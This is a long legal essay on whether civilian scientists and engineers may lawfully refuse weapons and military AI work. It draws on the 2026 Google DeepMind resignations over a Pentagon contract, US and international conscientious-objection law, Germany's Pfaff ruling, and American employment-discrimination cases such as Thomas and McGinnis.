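# The legal standing of civilian researchers to refuse state-directed weapons and AI work

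## What refusal means for a civilian researcher, and which laws decide it

A civilian researcher is a scientist or engineer outside the armed forces who works for a company, university, defence contractor, national laboratory or government agency. Governments rely on such people to build weapons and, increasingly, artificial intelligence, but some of them do not want to do this work. Whether they may lawfully refuse depends on what they refuse and who wants it done. Soldiers and conscripts have a fairly developed law of conscientious objection, which is a legal claim to be excused from a duty that would violate one's conscience. For civilians, the answer mostly depends on laws that were usually written for other purposes: employment and contract law, emergency economic powers, secrecy rules, export controls, and constitutional and treaty limits on forced work.

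The issue predates the current AI boom. In 2018, roughly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage. Several resigned, and Google abandoned the project, as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* recounts. In April 2026, Google signed a much broader contract with the Pentagon. Employees again petitioned and resigned, but the company kept the contract.

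### Acts of refusal and kinds of protection

Refusal can mean several acts, and the law treats them very differently. A physicist needs no special right to turn down a job at a weapons laboratory, because nobody has a duty to accept a job offer unless a labour draft is in force. A labour draft is a law that orders civilians into particular jobs or forbids them to leave.

Declining one assignment while keeping the job is much harder, because the employer ordinarily has the right to choose the work. An engineer who will work on anything except the targeting software needs a specific rule that overrides that right. This might be a statute that requires accommodation (a change the employer makes, such as a transfer, so that an employee need not act against a protected belief), a rule that protects people who refuse illegal acts, or a clause in her contract.

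Resigning avoids that problem, but it does not end every duty. Promises of confidentiality usually outlast the job, and so do secrecy obligations to the state. Speaking out therefore carries its own risks, whether the researcher resigns or stays. A researcher who is free to quit may also face limits on taking the same skills to another laboratory or country. These include non-compete clauses, export controls (rules requiring permission before goods, software, technical knowledge or technical help go to foreign countries or persons) and exit bans, which stop a person from leaving the country.

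Someone who asks whether a researcher "can" refuse may also be asking about any of three protections. Protection against dismissal limits the employer's power to fire the researcher, protection against punishment limits the state's power to fine or imprison her, and protection against compulsion means that nobody can make her do the work. A researcher can have some of these protections without the others. An American engineer at a private company who declines a lawful military project has committed no crime, and no court will order her to do the work, but her manager can probably dismiss her immediately. An engineer under a labour draft has a very secure job but could be imprisoned for leaving it.

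### At-will employment, notice and damages

Most American employees work at will. Unless a contract or union agreement provides otherwise, their employer can dismiss them at any time, for no reason or for any reason that a statute or court has not ruled out. Dismissal because of race or religion is prohibited throughout the country, and most states protect an employee who refuses to commit a crime. Moral objection to a lawful weapons contract is not in itself protected. Montana is the only state that generally requires good cause for dismissal once a probation period has ended.

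The employee can likewise leave at any time without giving a reason, and she owes no damages merely for leaving.

Many employees outside the United States, and some senior ones within it, have contracts with a fixed term or a notice period. In Britain, the law requires an employee with a month's service to give at least a week's notice, and contracts often require more. An employee who leaves early breaks the contract, and the employer can sue for the loss. The loss is roughly the cost of covering the work until the notice would have expired, minus the wages saved. It is often too small to justify a lawsuit, but a researcher who abandons a critical project halfway through a fixed term faces a greater risk.

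An employer can almost never get a court order forcing a researcher to work. American courts do not order people to perform contracts for personal service, and a British statute of 1992 forbids any court to compel an employee to do any work. Courts have sometimes barred the person from working for a competitor instead. In *Lumley v Wagner*, an English case of 1852, the judge would not order the opera singer Johanna Wagner to perform for the theatre manager who had engaged her, but he barred her from singing for a rival. The modern counterpart is the non-compete clause. British courts enforce such clauses when their scope and length are reasonable, while Californian law makes most of them void.

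An objector who resigns may still work through a notice period. René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on Android security, resigned over the Pentagon contract and described himself as a pacifist who would not work for militaries engaged in offensive warfare. He was to stay until 31 August 2026 to hand over his projects, according to Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026).

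Leaving can also have consequences outside the law of resignation. Employees who quit technology companies commonly lose shares that have not yet vested. A foreign researcher on an H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled workers, ordinarily has up to sixty days after the job ends to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Neither rule forbids refusal, but either would probably deter many people more than a possible claim for damages.

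### The Google DeepMind resignations of 2026

Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, based in London. The contract that set off the resignations lets the Pentagon use Google's AI in classified work for "any lawful government purpose". It says the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it requires the company to help adjust safety settings and filters when the government asks.

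Alex Turner, a research scientist in the San Francisco area, began with a different objection. In January 2026 officers of the Department of Homeland Security killed at least two people, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies within the department. His campaign soon widened to the Pentagon's demand that AI companies accept "all lawful use" of their models, which he took to include autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner (2026), in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, gives a dated account of what he tried:

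- In February he emailed the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, who never replied. He then organised a petition in which about 250 colleagues asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that crossed their red lines.
- In March he recruited signatories, Dean among them, for a court brief that supported the AI company Anthropic in its own dispute with the Pentagon. He also urged Google's lawyers to file a brief, which Google did not do.
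- On vacation days he wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language that required human control over each use of force. A seven-member review body of senior staff would advise on contracts, and management could overrule it only at the price of disclosure in a yearly internal report.
- In April he sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Some of their juniors discussed it with him. The senior staff never gave him an assessment.

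Google signed anyway, and Turner learned of it late at night from a group chat. He writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he left on 9 June 2026 and did not join another AI company. This is his own account, and he omits most of what people told him in private. His belief that Dean could have stopped the deal is a guess. The steps he describes are easier to believe, because he reproduces several of the messages and the press reported on the petition and the brief.

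Dean and Hassabis both signed a public pledge in 2018 to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner argues that signatories who stayed should have quit, renounced the pledge or explained how staying was consistent with it. This argument has some moral force, but a pledge of this sort is very unlikely to bind the signer legally, and it gives an employee no defence if her employer dismisses her for keeping it. Dean has since left Google, and a later version of *Why I Left Google DeepMind* notes that no public information connects his departure with the contract.

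Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently through the power grid. She objected first to Project Nimbus, the $1.2 billion 2021 agreement under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to Israel, and later to the Pentagon contract. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, describes how Liguori returned from maternity leave in August 2025 and wrote to her immediate colleagues, urging them to act. She asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels, where links containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaching a policy on aggressive language. She and more than 600 colleagues signed a letter asking Google's chief executive to refuse the Pentagon.

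*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after news of the contract, using sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, had resigned earlier that month. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language account of BBC interviews, reports that Kirsch thought Google's oversight was too weak for classified military uses. Google replied that it had strict policies against retaliation and channels where staff could safely raise concerns.

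No law stopped Turner or Liguori from leaving, and neither describes any attempt by Google or a government to keep them. Liguori's legal risk came from talking about her departure. Google's contracts with its British staff contained a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and she told Breese that she had always been prepared for dismissal but that "being sued by Google is different". Many DeepMind employees had accepted the promise as a condition of getting the job, and Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports doubts about whether Google could enforce it. In early November a Google executive told British staff that the company would not use the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. New hires will no longer face such restrictions after they leave, but existing contracts will not change, according to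 IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Liguori's contract therefore still contains the clause. An English court might well hold Google to its assurance, but she would be safer if the clause were removed.

Neither researcher describes being told to work on a military project. Liguori was assigned to work on the power grid. A right to decline particular assignments would have done little for her, because she objected to what her employer sold and to whom. General-purpose AI makes this situation common, because the people who improve a model like Google's Gemini improve it for every customer, and few of them will ever receive a task that explicitly involves weapons. The Pentagon contract may produce some clearer cases, since somebody at Google has to adjust those filters when the government asks.

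On 5 May 2026, British staff at Google DeepMind asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite (AFP, *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*, 2026). Their demands include a right to abstain from projects that violate an employee's "personal moral or ethical standards" (The Verge Today, 2026). Staff have also discussed "research strikes", in which they would stop improving Gemini. If Google agreed to the right to abstain, it would come from an agreement with the employer and would not depend on whether a statute protects the employee's belief. However, current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that staff have less bargaining power than they did in 2018.

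Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, would go further than a right to abstain. They argue that researchers lack any formal authority to refuse military uses of their work and that those who resist pay for it in their careers. Their remedy is an institutional veto, a protected power to block the transfer or deployment of research when a predefined risk appears. When an individual refuses, the project loses one worker and can carry on; a veto would stop the transfer itself. (Turner's review body would have fallen short of that, since it could only advise.)

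The paper supports the idea with a small model. When *n* actors share responsibility equally and α is the chance of coordination per actor, the enforceable fraction of responsibility is αⁿ⁻¹/*n*, or about 13 percent with the default values of six actors and α = 0.95. A veto raises the figure to 100 percent only by assumption, so the calculation illustrates the argument but gives no independent reason to believe it. The complaint about missing authority still fairly describes what happened at DeepMind, where employees could petition, draft and leave, and management could ignore all of it.

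### Degrees of a nationalized AI effort

All of this happened under an ordinary commercial contract. A nationalized AI effort, meaning the development of advanced AI under state direction, could use such contracts or much more coercive arrangements, and a researcher's legal position depends on which it uses.

When the state contracts with a company, it can enforce the contract against the company but not against its employees. A researcher's duty to do the work comes entirely from her own employment, so the questions are again whether her employer can dismiss her for refusing and what she may say afterwards. Classified contracts also require a security clearance, which is the government's decision to allow a person access to classified information. The government can revoke the clearance, and an employee who loses it may have no work she is allowed to do.

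A production order is a government order that requires a company to accept or prioritise a defence contract, or to allocate goods and services. The main American statute for such orders is the Defense Production Act of 1950. The hard questions concern the company, for instance whether the government can demand a product the company does not sell, or remove the company's conditions of use. An order addressed to a company does not by itself forbid its staff to resign. If enough of them resigned, the company might be unable to comply, and it is uncertain how a court would treat it.

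The effect of state ownership depends on whether it makes researchers government employees. The federal government owns Los Alamos National Laboratory, but a contractor runs it and employs most of the people who work there. Researchers who became federal employees would gain some protection for their speech, because the First Amendment limits how far a government employer can punish staff for speaking as citizens on public matters. Private employers face no such constitutional limit. But striking is a crime for federal employees, so a "research strike" of the sort DeepMind staff have discussed could lead to prosecution. Individual resignation would remain lawful.

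The state places a duty to work directly on the researcher only when it drafts the staff. A drafted researcher can't escape that duty by quitting, so the ban on involuntary servitude in the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which hardly matters to an employee who can leave, becomes central. So do the treaties on forced labour, meaning work exacted under threat of penalty from a person who has not offered it voluntarily. Conscientious objection would matter too, but the doctrine was built around military service, and it is doubtful how much of it would carry over to civilian researchers.

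By December 2026 the American effort relied on contracts. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, named eight companies in agreements on the use of AI on classified networks: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. The companies signed under some pressure, since the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused similar terms. But no publicly known production order had forced a leading AI company to hand over or retrain a model, and the government had not taken over any of those companies or drafted AI researchers. The United States has conscripted nobody into its armed forces since 1973, and no American law in force orders civilian scientists into AI work or forbids them to leave it.

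## Conscientious objection to military service, and why it usually excludes objection to one war

The American military draft is dormant, but the rules on who may refuse it remain law. They offer limited help to a researcher who wants to refuse military work on grounds of conscience. The exemption covers only service in the armed forces, and only people who object to all war qualify. Researchers who refuse military work often object to a particular weapon, customer or war, which lawyers call selective objection.

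### How an American claim works

Section 3806(j) of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title exempts people from "combatant training and service in the armed forces" if they are "conscientiously opposed to participation in war in any form" because of "religious training and belief". The exemption does not cover "a merely personal moral code" or views that are "essentially political, sociological, or philosophical".

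If Congress revived the draft, a man who received an induction order would take his claim to conscientious objector status to a local board, and he could appeal if the board refused him. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Clay v. United States* (1971), he would have to prove that he opposes war in any form, that his opposition rests on religious training and belief as the courts have interpreted those words, and that he is sincere. The board would have to judge his own objection to war, regardless of what his church teaches.

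Clay was the boxer Muhammad Ali, under his earlier name. He claimed exemption as a member of the Nation of Islam. The FBI interviewed about 35 people about him, and a retired judge heard his testimony, found him sincere and recommended granting the exemption. The Department of Justice nevertheless advised the appeal board that he failed all three tests. In its view, he objected only to some wars, his reasons were political and racial, and he had raised them only when service was imminent. The board denied his claim without giving reasons, and a court later convicted him of refusing induction.

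By the time Muhammad Ali's case reached the Supreme Court, the government had conceded that his beliefs were religious and sincere. It still argued that he was a selective objector, since he had testified that Muslims could fight in a war declared by Allah. The justices did not decide that question. They reversed the conviction because nobody could tell whether the board had rejected his claim on the ground that his beliefs were not religious or not sincere.

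The government could hardly have contested the religious basis of Ali's beliefs, because the U.S. Supreme Court had already interpreted "religious" broadly. *United States v. Seeger* (1965) concerned a man who left open whether a Supreme Being existed and cited Plato, Aristotle and Spinoza in support of a "purely ethical creed". The draft authorities accepted that he was sincere but denied him an exemption because the statute then defined religious belief by reference to a Supreme Being. The Court ruled for Seeger, holding that a belief qualifies if it is sincere and fills the same place in a person's life as belief in God fills in the life of someone who clearly qualifies.

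Elliott Welsh went further and crossed out the words "my religious training and" on his form. He received a three-year prison sentence, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Welsh v. United States* (1970). In the main opinion, four justices held that purely moral beliefs qualify for exemption if a person holds them with the strength of traditional religious conviction. Justice Harlan thought they had rewritten the statute. He provided the fifth vote for Welsh because he believed that exempting only theists would violate the constitutional ban on establishing a religion.

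Welsh's objection was partly political. He had told his draft board that the military complex wasted human and material resources. This did not matter to the four justices, because they read the exclusion of political views as covering only people whose beliefs are shallow or rest solely on policy, pragmatism or expediency. An atheist engineer with strong opinions about American foreign policy could therefore pass the religious test today, but he would still have to oppose every war to qualify for the exemption.

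An objector whose claim succeeds must still serve. One who rejects only combat goes into the armed forces as a noncombatant, such as a medic. One who also rejects noncombatant service must do civilian work "contributing to the maintenance of the national health, safety, or interest" for 24 months, the statutory term for draftees. The Director of Selective Service, who runs the draft system, must find the work. Anyone who knowingly refuses it commits the same offence as a draft refuser and can go to prison for up to five years.

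During the Second World War, about 12,000 American objectors did civilian work instead of military service, in forestry camps, mental hospitals and elsewhere. Thirty-six of them volunteered for a University of Minnesota experiment in which researchers half-starved them to learn how to feed famine victims. Other countries have deliberately made this alternative unattractive. South Korea, which imprisoned objectors for decades, now requires them to live and work in prisons for 36 months, twice the length of ordinary army service.

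### Objectors already in uniform

Someone who joined the armed forces voluntarily may come to object later. The Department of Defense's *Conscientious Objectors* (2017) sets out the procedure, and *Conscientious Objection in the US Military*, a March 2026 overview, still treats it as the governing instruction. Applicants request either discharge or noncombatant duties. They explain in writing what they believe, how they came to believe it and when the belief became incompatible with their service. A chaplain conducts a non-confidential interview and reports on the applicant's sincerity, and a mental health professional evaluates the applicant.

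An investigating officer from outside the applicant's chain of command then holds a hearing, where the applicant may have a lawyer at his own expense. The headquarters of his military department makes the final decision.

The applicant must prove his case by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard. If his objection is moral rather than religious, he must also show that the belief is the primary controlling force in his life. An applicant is ineligible if he already held his objection before he joined and could have raised it with the draft authorities but did not.

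The Defense Department's instruction on conscientious objectors also excludes objection to one war. *DoD Updates Policy on Conscientious Objectors* (Aftergood, 2007) quotes an earlier version, under which a person who wants to choose his war "is not a Conscientious Objector under the law". The same version allowed applicants to believe in spiritual war between good and evil. The procedure is only for service members, so a civilian programmer employed by the department cannot use it.

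### Gillette, Negre and the reasons for refusing selective objectors

The limit to "war in any form" was fully tested during the Vietnam War. Gillette refused to report for induction. He said he would fight to defend the country or in a United Nations peacekeeping operation, but he considered the Vietnam War unjust, a view he based on what he called a humanist approach to religion. Louis Negre, a devout Catholic, let the army induct and train him, partly because he wanted to hear its explanation of the war before he judged it. When he was ordered to Vietnam, he applied for a discharge. Nobody disputed either man's sincerity.

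In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled eight to one against both objectors. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the Court, first rejected a grammatical argument. Lawyers for objectors had suggested that "in any form" might describe "participation" instead of "war", so that a man who rejected every form of participation in the Vietnam War would qualify. Marshall answered that this would make the section incoherent, because it plainly covers people who accept noncombatant participation. Malament (1972), in *Selective Conscientious Objection and the Gillette Decision*, disagreed with the Court on much else but also found the alternative reading farfetched.

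Malament described a harder case, which he called contingent pacifism, in which someone accepts that a just war is possible in principle but firmly believes that no war he could actually face would be just. In 1955 the Supreme Court had exempted a Jehovah's Witness who was willing to fight for "Kingdom interests", because God had commanded no such war since biblical times. It later declined to hear the appeal of a Catholic who believed there had never been a just war and never could be, which left his conviction in place. The two men's positions are difficult to distinguish on principle. One of Malament's examples was a person who thinks no war is just when armies fight it with indiscriminate aerial weapons. Somebody who believes the same about autonomous weapons, and expects every future war to involve them, would also be a contingent pacifist, a position *Gillette* did not explicitly rule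 out.

The constitutional argument started from neutrality between religions. The exemption excuses a Quaker, whose faith forbids all war, but not an equally sincere Catholic whose faith requires him to fight in just wars and forbids him to fight in unjust ones. Justice Douglas, the lone dissenter, set out this Catholic teaching at length in Negre's case. He quoted the sixteenth-century theologian Francisco de Vitoria, who wrote that a subject convinced of a war's injustice "ought not to serve in it, even on the command of his prince". On this view, Negre could not have claimed to be a pacifist without misstating his religion. Douglas thought the First Amendment protected Negre's conscience and that Congress had no power to limit that protection to pacifists.

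Marshall replied that the statute names no church and that its only test is whether the individual opposes all war. He reasoned that Congress had secular reasons for drawing the line there, so the unequal effect on Catholics did not amount to favouring another faith. This is a reasonable answer as constitutional law, but it does little to justify the line itself, because that justification depends entirely on how good the secular reasons are.

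The main justification for excluding selective objectors was fairness. Marshall argued that selective objections have no natural limit and that draft boards could not sort them consistently. A footnote lists what an objector might care about: the purpose of the war, its legality, the character of the enemy, the likely benefits, and "whether certain weapons should be used at all". Many such objections, in his view, would be political and hard to separate from those rooted in conscience. But boards were already making a very similar judgment, because *Welsh* required them to look past an applicant's political opinions and ask whether he also held a deep moral conviction. They could have asked a selective objector the same question without deciding whether the war was unjust.

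Marshall worried that a board could believe a man was outraged by one feature of a war, yet have no good way to tell whether he had sincerely concluded that the whole war was unjust and that he must take no part in it. The problem is real, but probably one of degree. Two years of compulsory civilian work would deter some people who were merely reluctant to serve, so boards would not have to detect every false claim by questioning.

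He also worried that, of two men with the same objection, the one who was more articulate, better educated or better advised would win. He may well have been right, but the same is true of the exemption for pacifists, as Seeger's references to Spinoza suggest, and nobody took that as a reason to abolish it.

He also argued that belief in the injustice of a war may change as the war changes. A man might object in spring to a campaign that ends by autumn. Subsection (k) of the statute already addresses this by ending any exemption once its cause has ceased to exist. Applying that rule to thousands of selective objectors would be tedious, but the same principle applies to a student or a father.

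Marshall made a stronger point when he asked why objection to one war should excuse a man from all military service, including operations with only "remote or tenuous" links to the conflict. Both men had asked for complete release, and neither explained why the army could not have kept him and sent him somewhere else. A request to be excused only from serving in Vietnam would have answered this objection, though another soldier would then have gone in the objector's place.

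The government's broadest argument was that citizens should not be able to opt out of decisions made democratically. Marshall refused to rest the case on it, because the same reasoning would also rule out the exemption for pacifists. He did accept that public trust in the draft could suffer if people thought boards were excusing men capriciously. This concern is the most likely to persuade a legislature in a deeply unpopular war, with claims in the tens of thousands. But it is a prediction, and the Court had no experience with a selective exemption to base it on.

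The justices wrote that Congress would not have acted irrationally had it exempted selective objectors, so a future Congress could do so by amending a few words. Unless Congress changes the law, the Constitution is unlikely to help them. The Court suggested in a footnote that the Constitution does not require an exemption even for pacifists. Seng thought in *Conscientious Objection* (1992) that broad appeals to freedom of religion or conscience were unlikely to succeed after *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), which allowed general laws to burden religious practice. Congress partly reversed that result in 1993 with the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which makes the federal government justify substantial burdens on religious exercise. There has been no draft since, so courts have not decided whether a selective objector with religious reasons could use the Act against one.

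### The international right

Seng reported that international law had not traditionally required states to excuse objectors. The 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion in Article 18, but that article does not mention military service. Its article on forced labour refers to objectors only "in countries where conscientious objection is recognized", which many governments took as permission not to recognise it.

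The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, took a different view in its General Comment 22 of 1993. It concluded that a right to object can be derived from Article 18, because an obligation to use lethal force may seriously conflict with a person's conscience. The committee also rejected distinctions between objectors based on the nature of their beliefs. General comments carry authority but do not bind states as a judgment would. The United States ratified the covenant in 1992 but declared that the covenant's main articles do not take effect in its courts without further legislation, so an American draftee could not rely on Article 18 alone.

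European states have a firmer obligation. Vahan Bayatyan, a Jehovah's Witness in Armenia, refused military service in 2001 and offered to do civilian work. Armenia had no such option at the time, and he spent about ten months in prison. In *Bayatyan v. Armenia* (2011), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held by sixteen votes to one that Armenia had violated his freedom of religion under Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 9 applies when the duty to serve creates a "serious and insurmountable conflict" with a person's conscience or deeply held beliefs, religious or otherwise. The judges abandoned decisions going back to the 1960s that had left the matter to each state. By 2011 almost every Council of Europe member with conscription offered an alternative, and Armenia had promised to introduce one.

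This partly answers Hammer's complaint, in *The International Human Right to Freedom of Conscience*, that judges and scholars have tied conscience too closely to religion. It does not settle whether selective objection is protected, since Bayatyan opposed all military service. In *Enver Aydemir v. Turkey* (2016), the same court held that Article 9 did not cover the objection of a man who refused to serve a secular state but would have served one governed by Islamic law.

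Lynd and Lynd, in *Moral Injury and Conscientious Objection*, assert that international law supports selective objection, including objection to particular methods of war such as drones. This claim has some support. In 1978 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution recognising a right to refuse service in forces that enforced apartheid, and refugee law protects some people who flee service that would involve them in war crimes. But the refugee rule depends more on the army's conduct than on the objector's beliefs, and neither source establishes a general right to refuse service in particular wars. As Lynd and Lynd acknowledge, Israel does not recognise selective objection, although many Israelis have refused to serve in the occupied Palestinian territories.

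### Australia's statute and Major Pfaff's software

Australia has enacted the kind of selective exemption that *Gillette* left to Congress. Since 1992, its Defence Act has exempted from wartime conscription people whose conscientious beliefs forbid them to take part in a particular war or particular warlike operations. The belief need not be religious, but it must be a fundamental conviction about right and wrong that the person feels bound to follow. Special tribunals would hear disputed claims. Australia last conscripted anyone in 1972, so no one has used the exemption. The Act shows that a legislature can write a selective exemption, but Marshall's prediction about administering one remains untested.

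The German exception comes from a court ruling and has been used. It is also the closest military law has come to the situation of an AI researcher. Florian Pfaff, a major in the German armed forces, worked on an administrative and logistics software project. In April 2003, shortly after the invasion of Iraq, he asked whether his work might support the war, which he considered illegal. When his superior could not rule it out, Pfaff refused to continue. A military disciplinary court demoted him to captain in 2004.

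The Federal Administrative Court acquitted Pfaff in June 2005, relying on the general protection of freedom of conscience in Article 4(1) of the German constitution. Article 4(3) protects people who refuse armed war service altogether, and the Federal Constitutional Court had held in 1960 that it does not cover objection to a particular war. Pfaff did not need Article 4(3), because he was not asking to leave the army. The judges held that a soldier who stays in the army keeps his ordinary freedom of conscience. If he credibly shows a serious moral conflict, the army must offer him another task that respects his conscience, without penalising him. The judges also had grave doubts about the legality of the Iraq war and of Germany's support for it, but they did not have to settle either question.

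The judgment would matter to a programmer because Pfaff won even though his link to the fighting was indirect and uncertain, and because the remedy was a different assignment. Marshall asked why objection to one conflict should excuse a man from everything, and under this remedy it does not. It is doubtful how far other courts would follow the judgment, because German constitutional law gives conscience unusually strong protection, and the court might have been less sympathetic if the war had been less controversial.

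### Why a civilian gains nothing from the exemption

Ali, Bayatyan and Pfaff each faced a duty that the state had imposed or could enforce through military discipline. An engineer at a private AI company has no such duty to be exempted from, and a draft board has no authority over her manager. Any right to decline an assignment has to come from employment law.

Working for the government does not by itself qualify a civilian researcher for the exemption. Seng recounts the case of Ryan, an FBI agent who refused on religious grounds to investigate a pacifist group that the bureau had linked to vandalism at a recruiting office. The FBI dismissed him nine months before he could have retired with an immediate pension, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1991. His reasons were close to those of a classic conscientious objector, but he was not refusing military service.

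A new draft could even tie some researchers more tightly to military work. Under section 3806(h) the President may defer people whose scientific work is necessary to the national health, safety or interest. The deferment depends on the work and ends with it. A young man who resigned from a defence laboratory for reasons of conscience could therefore lose his protection and receive an induction order. He would then need to qualify as an objector to all war, having just shown that he was willing to do weapons research for a time. (A labour draft would raise different questions.)

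If a court or Congress declared research to be a form of "participation in war", that alone would not give civilian employees a right to refuse it. In section 3806(j), that phrase describes the belief a person must hold. The exemption itself is from "combatant training and service in the armed forces", which does not include civilian jobs. Congress would also have to create a right against employers or against whatever authority assigned the work.

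Treating research as participation in war might help drafted programmers a little. A 1949 executive order defines noncombatant service to include assignments whose main function does not require the use of arms in combat, provided that the objector finds the assignment acceptable. A recognised objector whom the army told to write targeting software could already refuse on that ground. Treating research as participation would strengthen his case but also make recognition harder to obtain. A man who had spent two years improving a model for the Pentagon would count as having participated in war voluntarily, and a board could reasonably ask when he had changed his mind.

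Most of the researchers who have protested would fail in any case, because they do not oppose all war. Alex Turner, who proposed terms for the military use of Google's AI, is very unlikely to count as a pacifist. René Mayrhofer called himself a pacifist, but his stated refusal covered militaries engaged in offensive warfare. A board would want to know whether he would help a country defend itself. Courts have allowed objectors to use force to defend themselves, their families and people under immediate attack, but have not extended this to national defence.

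A right to refuse war research would also need a limit on which work it covers. Missile guidance software clearly contributes to war, but a general-purpose model that a military customer later adapts is much harder to classify, as is work like Sofia Liguori's on the power grid. Taxpayers have taken the argument furthest by refusing to pay for armies, and Seng reports that American courts have consistently rejected their constitutional claims. How strict the limit should be depends on what a successful objector is excused from. If the objector leaves the war effort altogether, the state has good reason to demand a close connection between the work and the fighting. The German court could be generous to Pfaff partly because the army only had to find him other work.

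## Refusing an assignment on grounds of conscience in American employment law

American civilians have a rough counterpart to Major Pfaff's remedy in Germany, which was a different task instead of a discharge. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least fifteen employees from discriminating on the basis of religion. Since 1972 it has also required them to accommodate an employee's religious practice unless they cannot reasonably do so "without undue hardship on the conduct of the employer's business". Declining a particular task can count as a religious practice. The Act can help selective objectors whom a draft board would turn away, because it does not require an employee to oppose all war. It does much less for engineers whose objection is political or technical. They have to rely on state wrongful-dismissal law or on the federal law that protects collective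 protest.

### Which beliefs qualify

The employee must first show a sincere belief that counts as religious. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Guidelines on Discrimination Because of Religion* (1980), religious practices include "moral or ethical beliefs as to what is right and wrong" that a person sincerely holds with the strength of traditional religious views. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, took this standard from the military draft cases *Seeger* and *Welsh*. An atheist whose conscience forbids weapons work can therefore qualify. The commission's older *Directives Transmittal* on religious discrimination accepts a belief that only one person holds, but not a "mere personal preference".

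The guidelines do not bind courts, and the Supreme Court has never directly ruled that Title VII covers purely secular objections of conscience. Some appeals courts look for something closer to a system of belief. In *Fallon v. Mercy Catholic Medical Center* (2017), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against a hospital worker who refused a flu vaccine. He believed that he must not harm his own body and that the vaccine might do more harm than good. The judges thought his objection came mainly from worry about his health and disagreement with the medical consensus. They also thought that a single moral rule did not amount to a religion.

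A purely technical safety objection fails for much the same reason. An engineer who refuses to build a targeting tool because it misidentifies vehicles is making a factual judgment, and she would presumably do the work once the errors were fixed. A political objection also fails if it is only about policy, such as a belief that the government is fighting the wrong war. No federal statute stops a private employer from dismissing someone over politics. California, where many leading AI companies are based, forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, but a court would probably not regard refusing assigned work as a political activity.

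The employee must also show that the task conflicts with the belief. She has a good deal of freedom to decide which work is too closely connected to weapons, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981). Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, made sheet steel in a foundry until the company closed his department and moved him to one that made tank turrets. He looked for a transfer, but every remaining department worked directly on weapons, so he asked to be laid off. The company refused, he quit, and Indiana denied him unemployment benefits.

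Indiana's highest court considered Thomas's objection to making tank turrets more a "personal philosophical choice" than a religious one. He was willing to make steel that another firm might turn into a tank, and another Jehovah's Witness at the plant saw nothing wrong with working on the turrets. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Thomas by eight votes to one. It held that judges could not call the line he drew between acceptable and unacceptable work unreasonable, or decide which of the two Witnesses understood their faith correctly.

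*Thomas* was a constitutional case, but courts are similarly reluctant to judge religious reasoning under Title VII. An engineer who will improve a general-purpose model but won't adapt it for targeting makes a distinction much like Thomas's. If she is sincere and her belief is religious, a court should accept the distinction, even if her colleagues find it arbitrary.

Thomas won unemployment benefits from the state, but the ruling did not restore his job. It could still matter to a religious researcher whose laboratory switches entirely to military work, because people who leave a job voluntarily usually lose those benefits. A secular objector has a weaker case, since the opinion limited this constitutional protection to beliefs "rooted in religion". *Employment Division v. Smith* did not overrule the benefit cases.

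### Notice and accommodation

An employer can hardly accommodate a conflict it doesn't know about, so an employee should say which work she cannot do and that her reason is religious or moral, preferably in writing and before anyone orders her to do it.

In an early example, Diana McGinnis, a window clerk at the Berkeley post office, refused to process draft registration forms. The Postal Service began requiring clerks to hand out, check and collect the forms in the summer of 1980. McGinnis had followed the Quaker peace testimony since childhood, although she was not a formal member of a Quaker meeting. On 21 July she told her postmaster that she objected to processing the forms. She then quietly sent registrants, about five a day, to other windows. A week later the postmaster saw her do it and ordered her to hand out a form. When she refused, he sent her home, and the next day a supervisor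 gave her thirty days' notice of dismissal.

In *McGinnis v. United States Postal Service* (1980), a federal judge in the Northern District of California issued a preliminary injunction that kept McGinnis, a postal clerk, in her job. When the government questioned whether her belief was genuinely religious, the judge replied that she was risking her livelihood for it. The Postal Service had made almost no effort to accommodate her, though it had accommodated objectors elsewhere. It warned that many other clerks might make the same request, but the judge wanted evidence of actual disruption and found only speculation. Her union's support also helped her case, as did the fact that none of her immediate colleagues seemed to mind.

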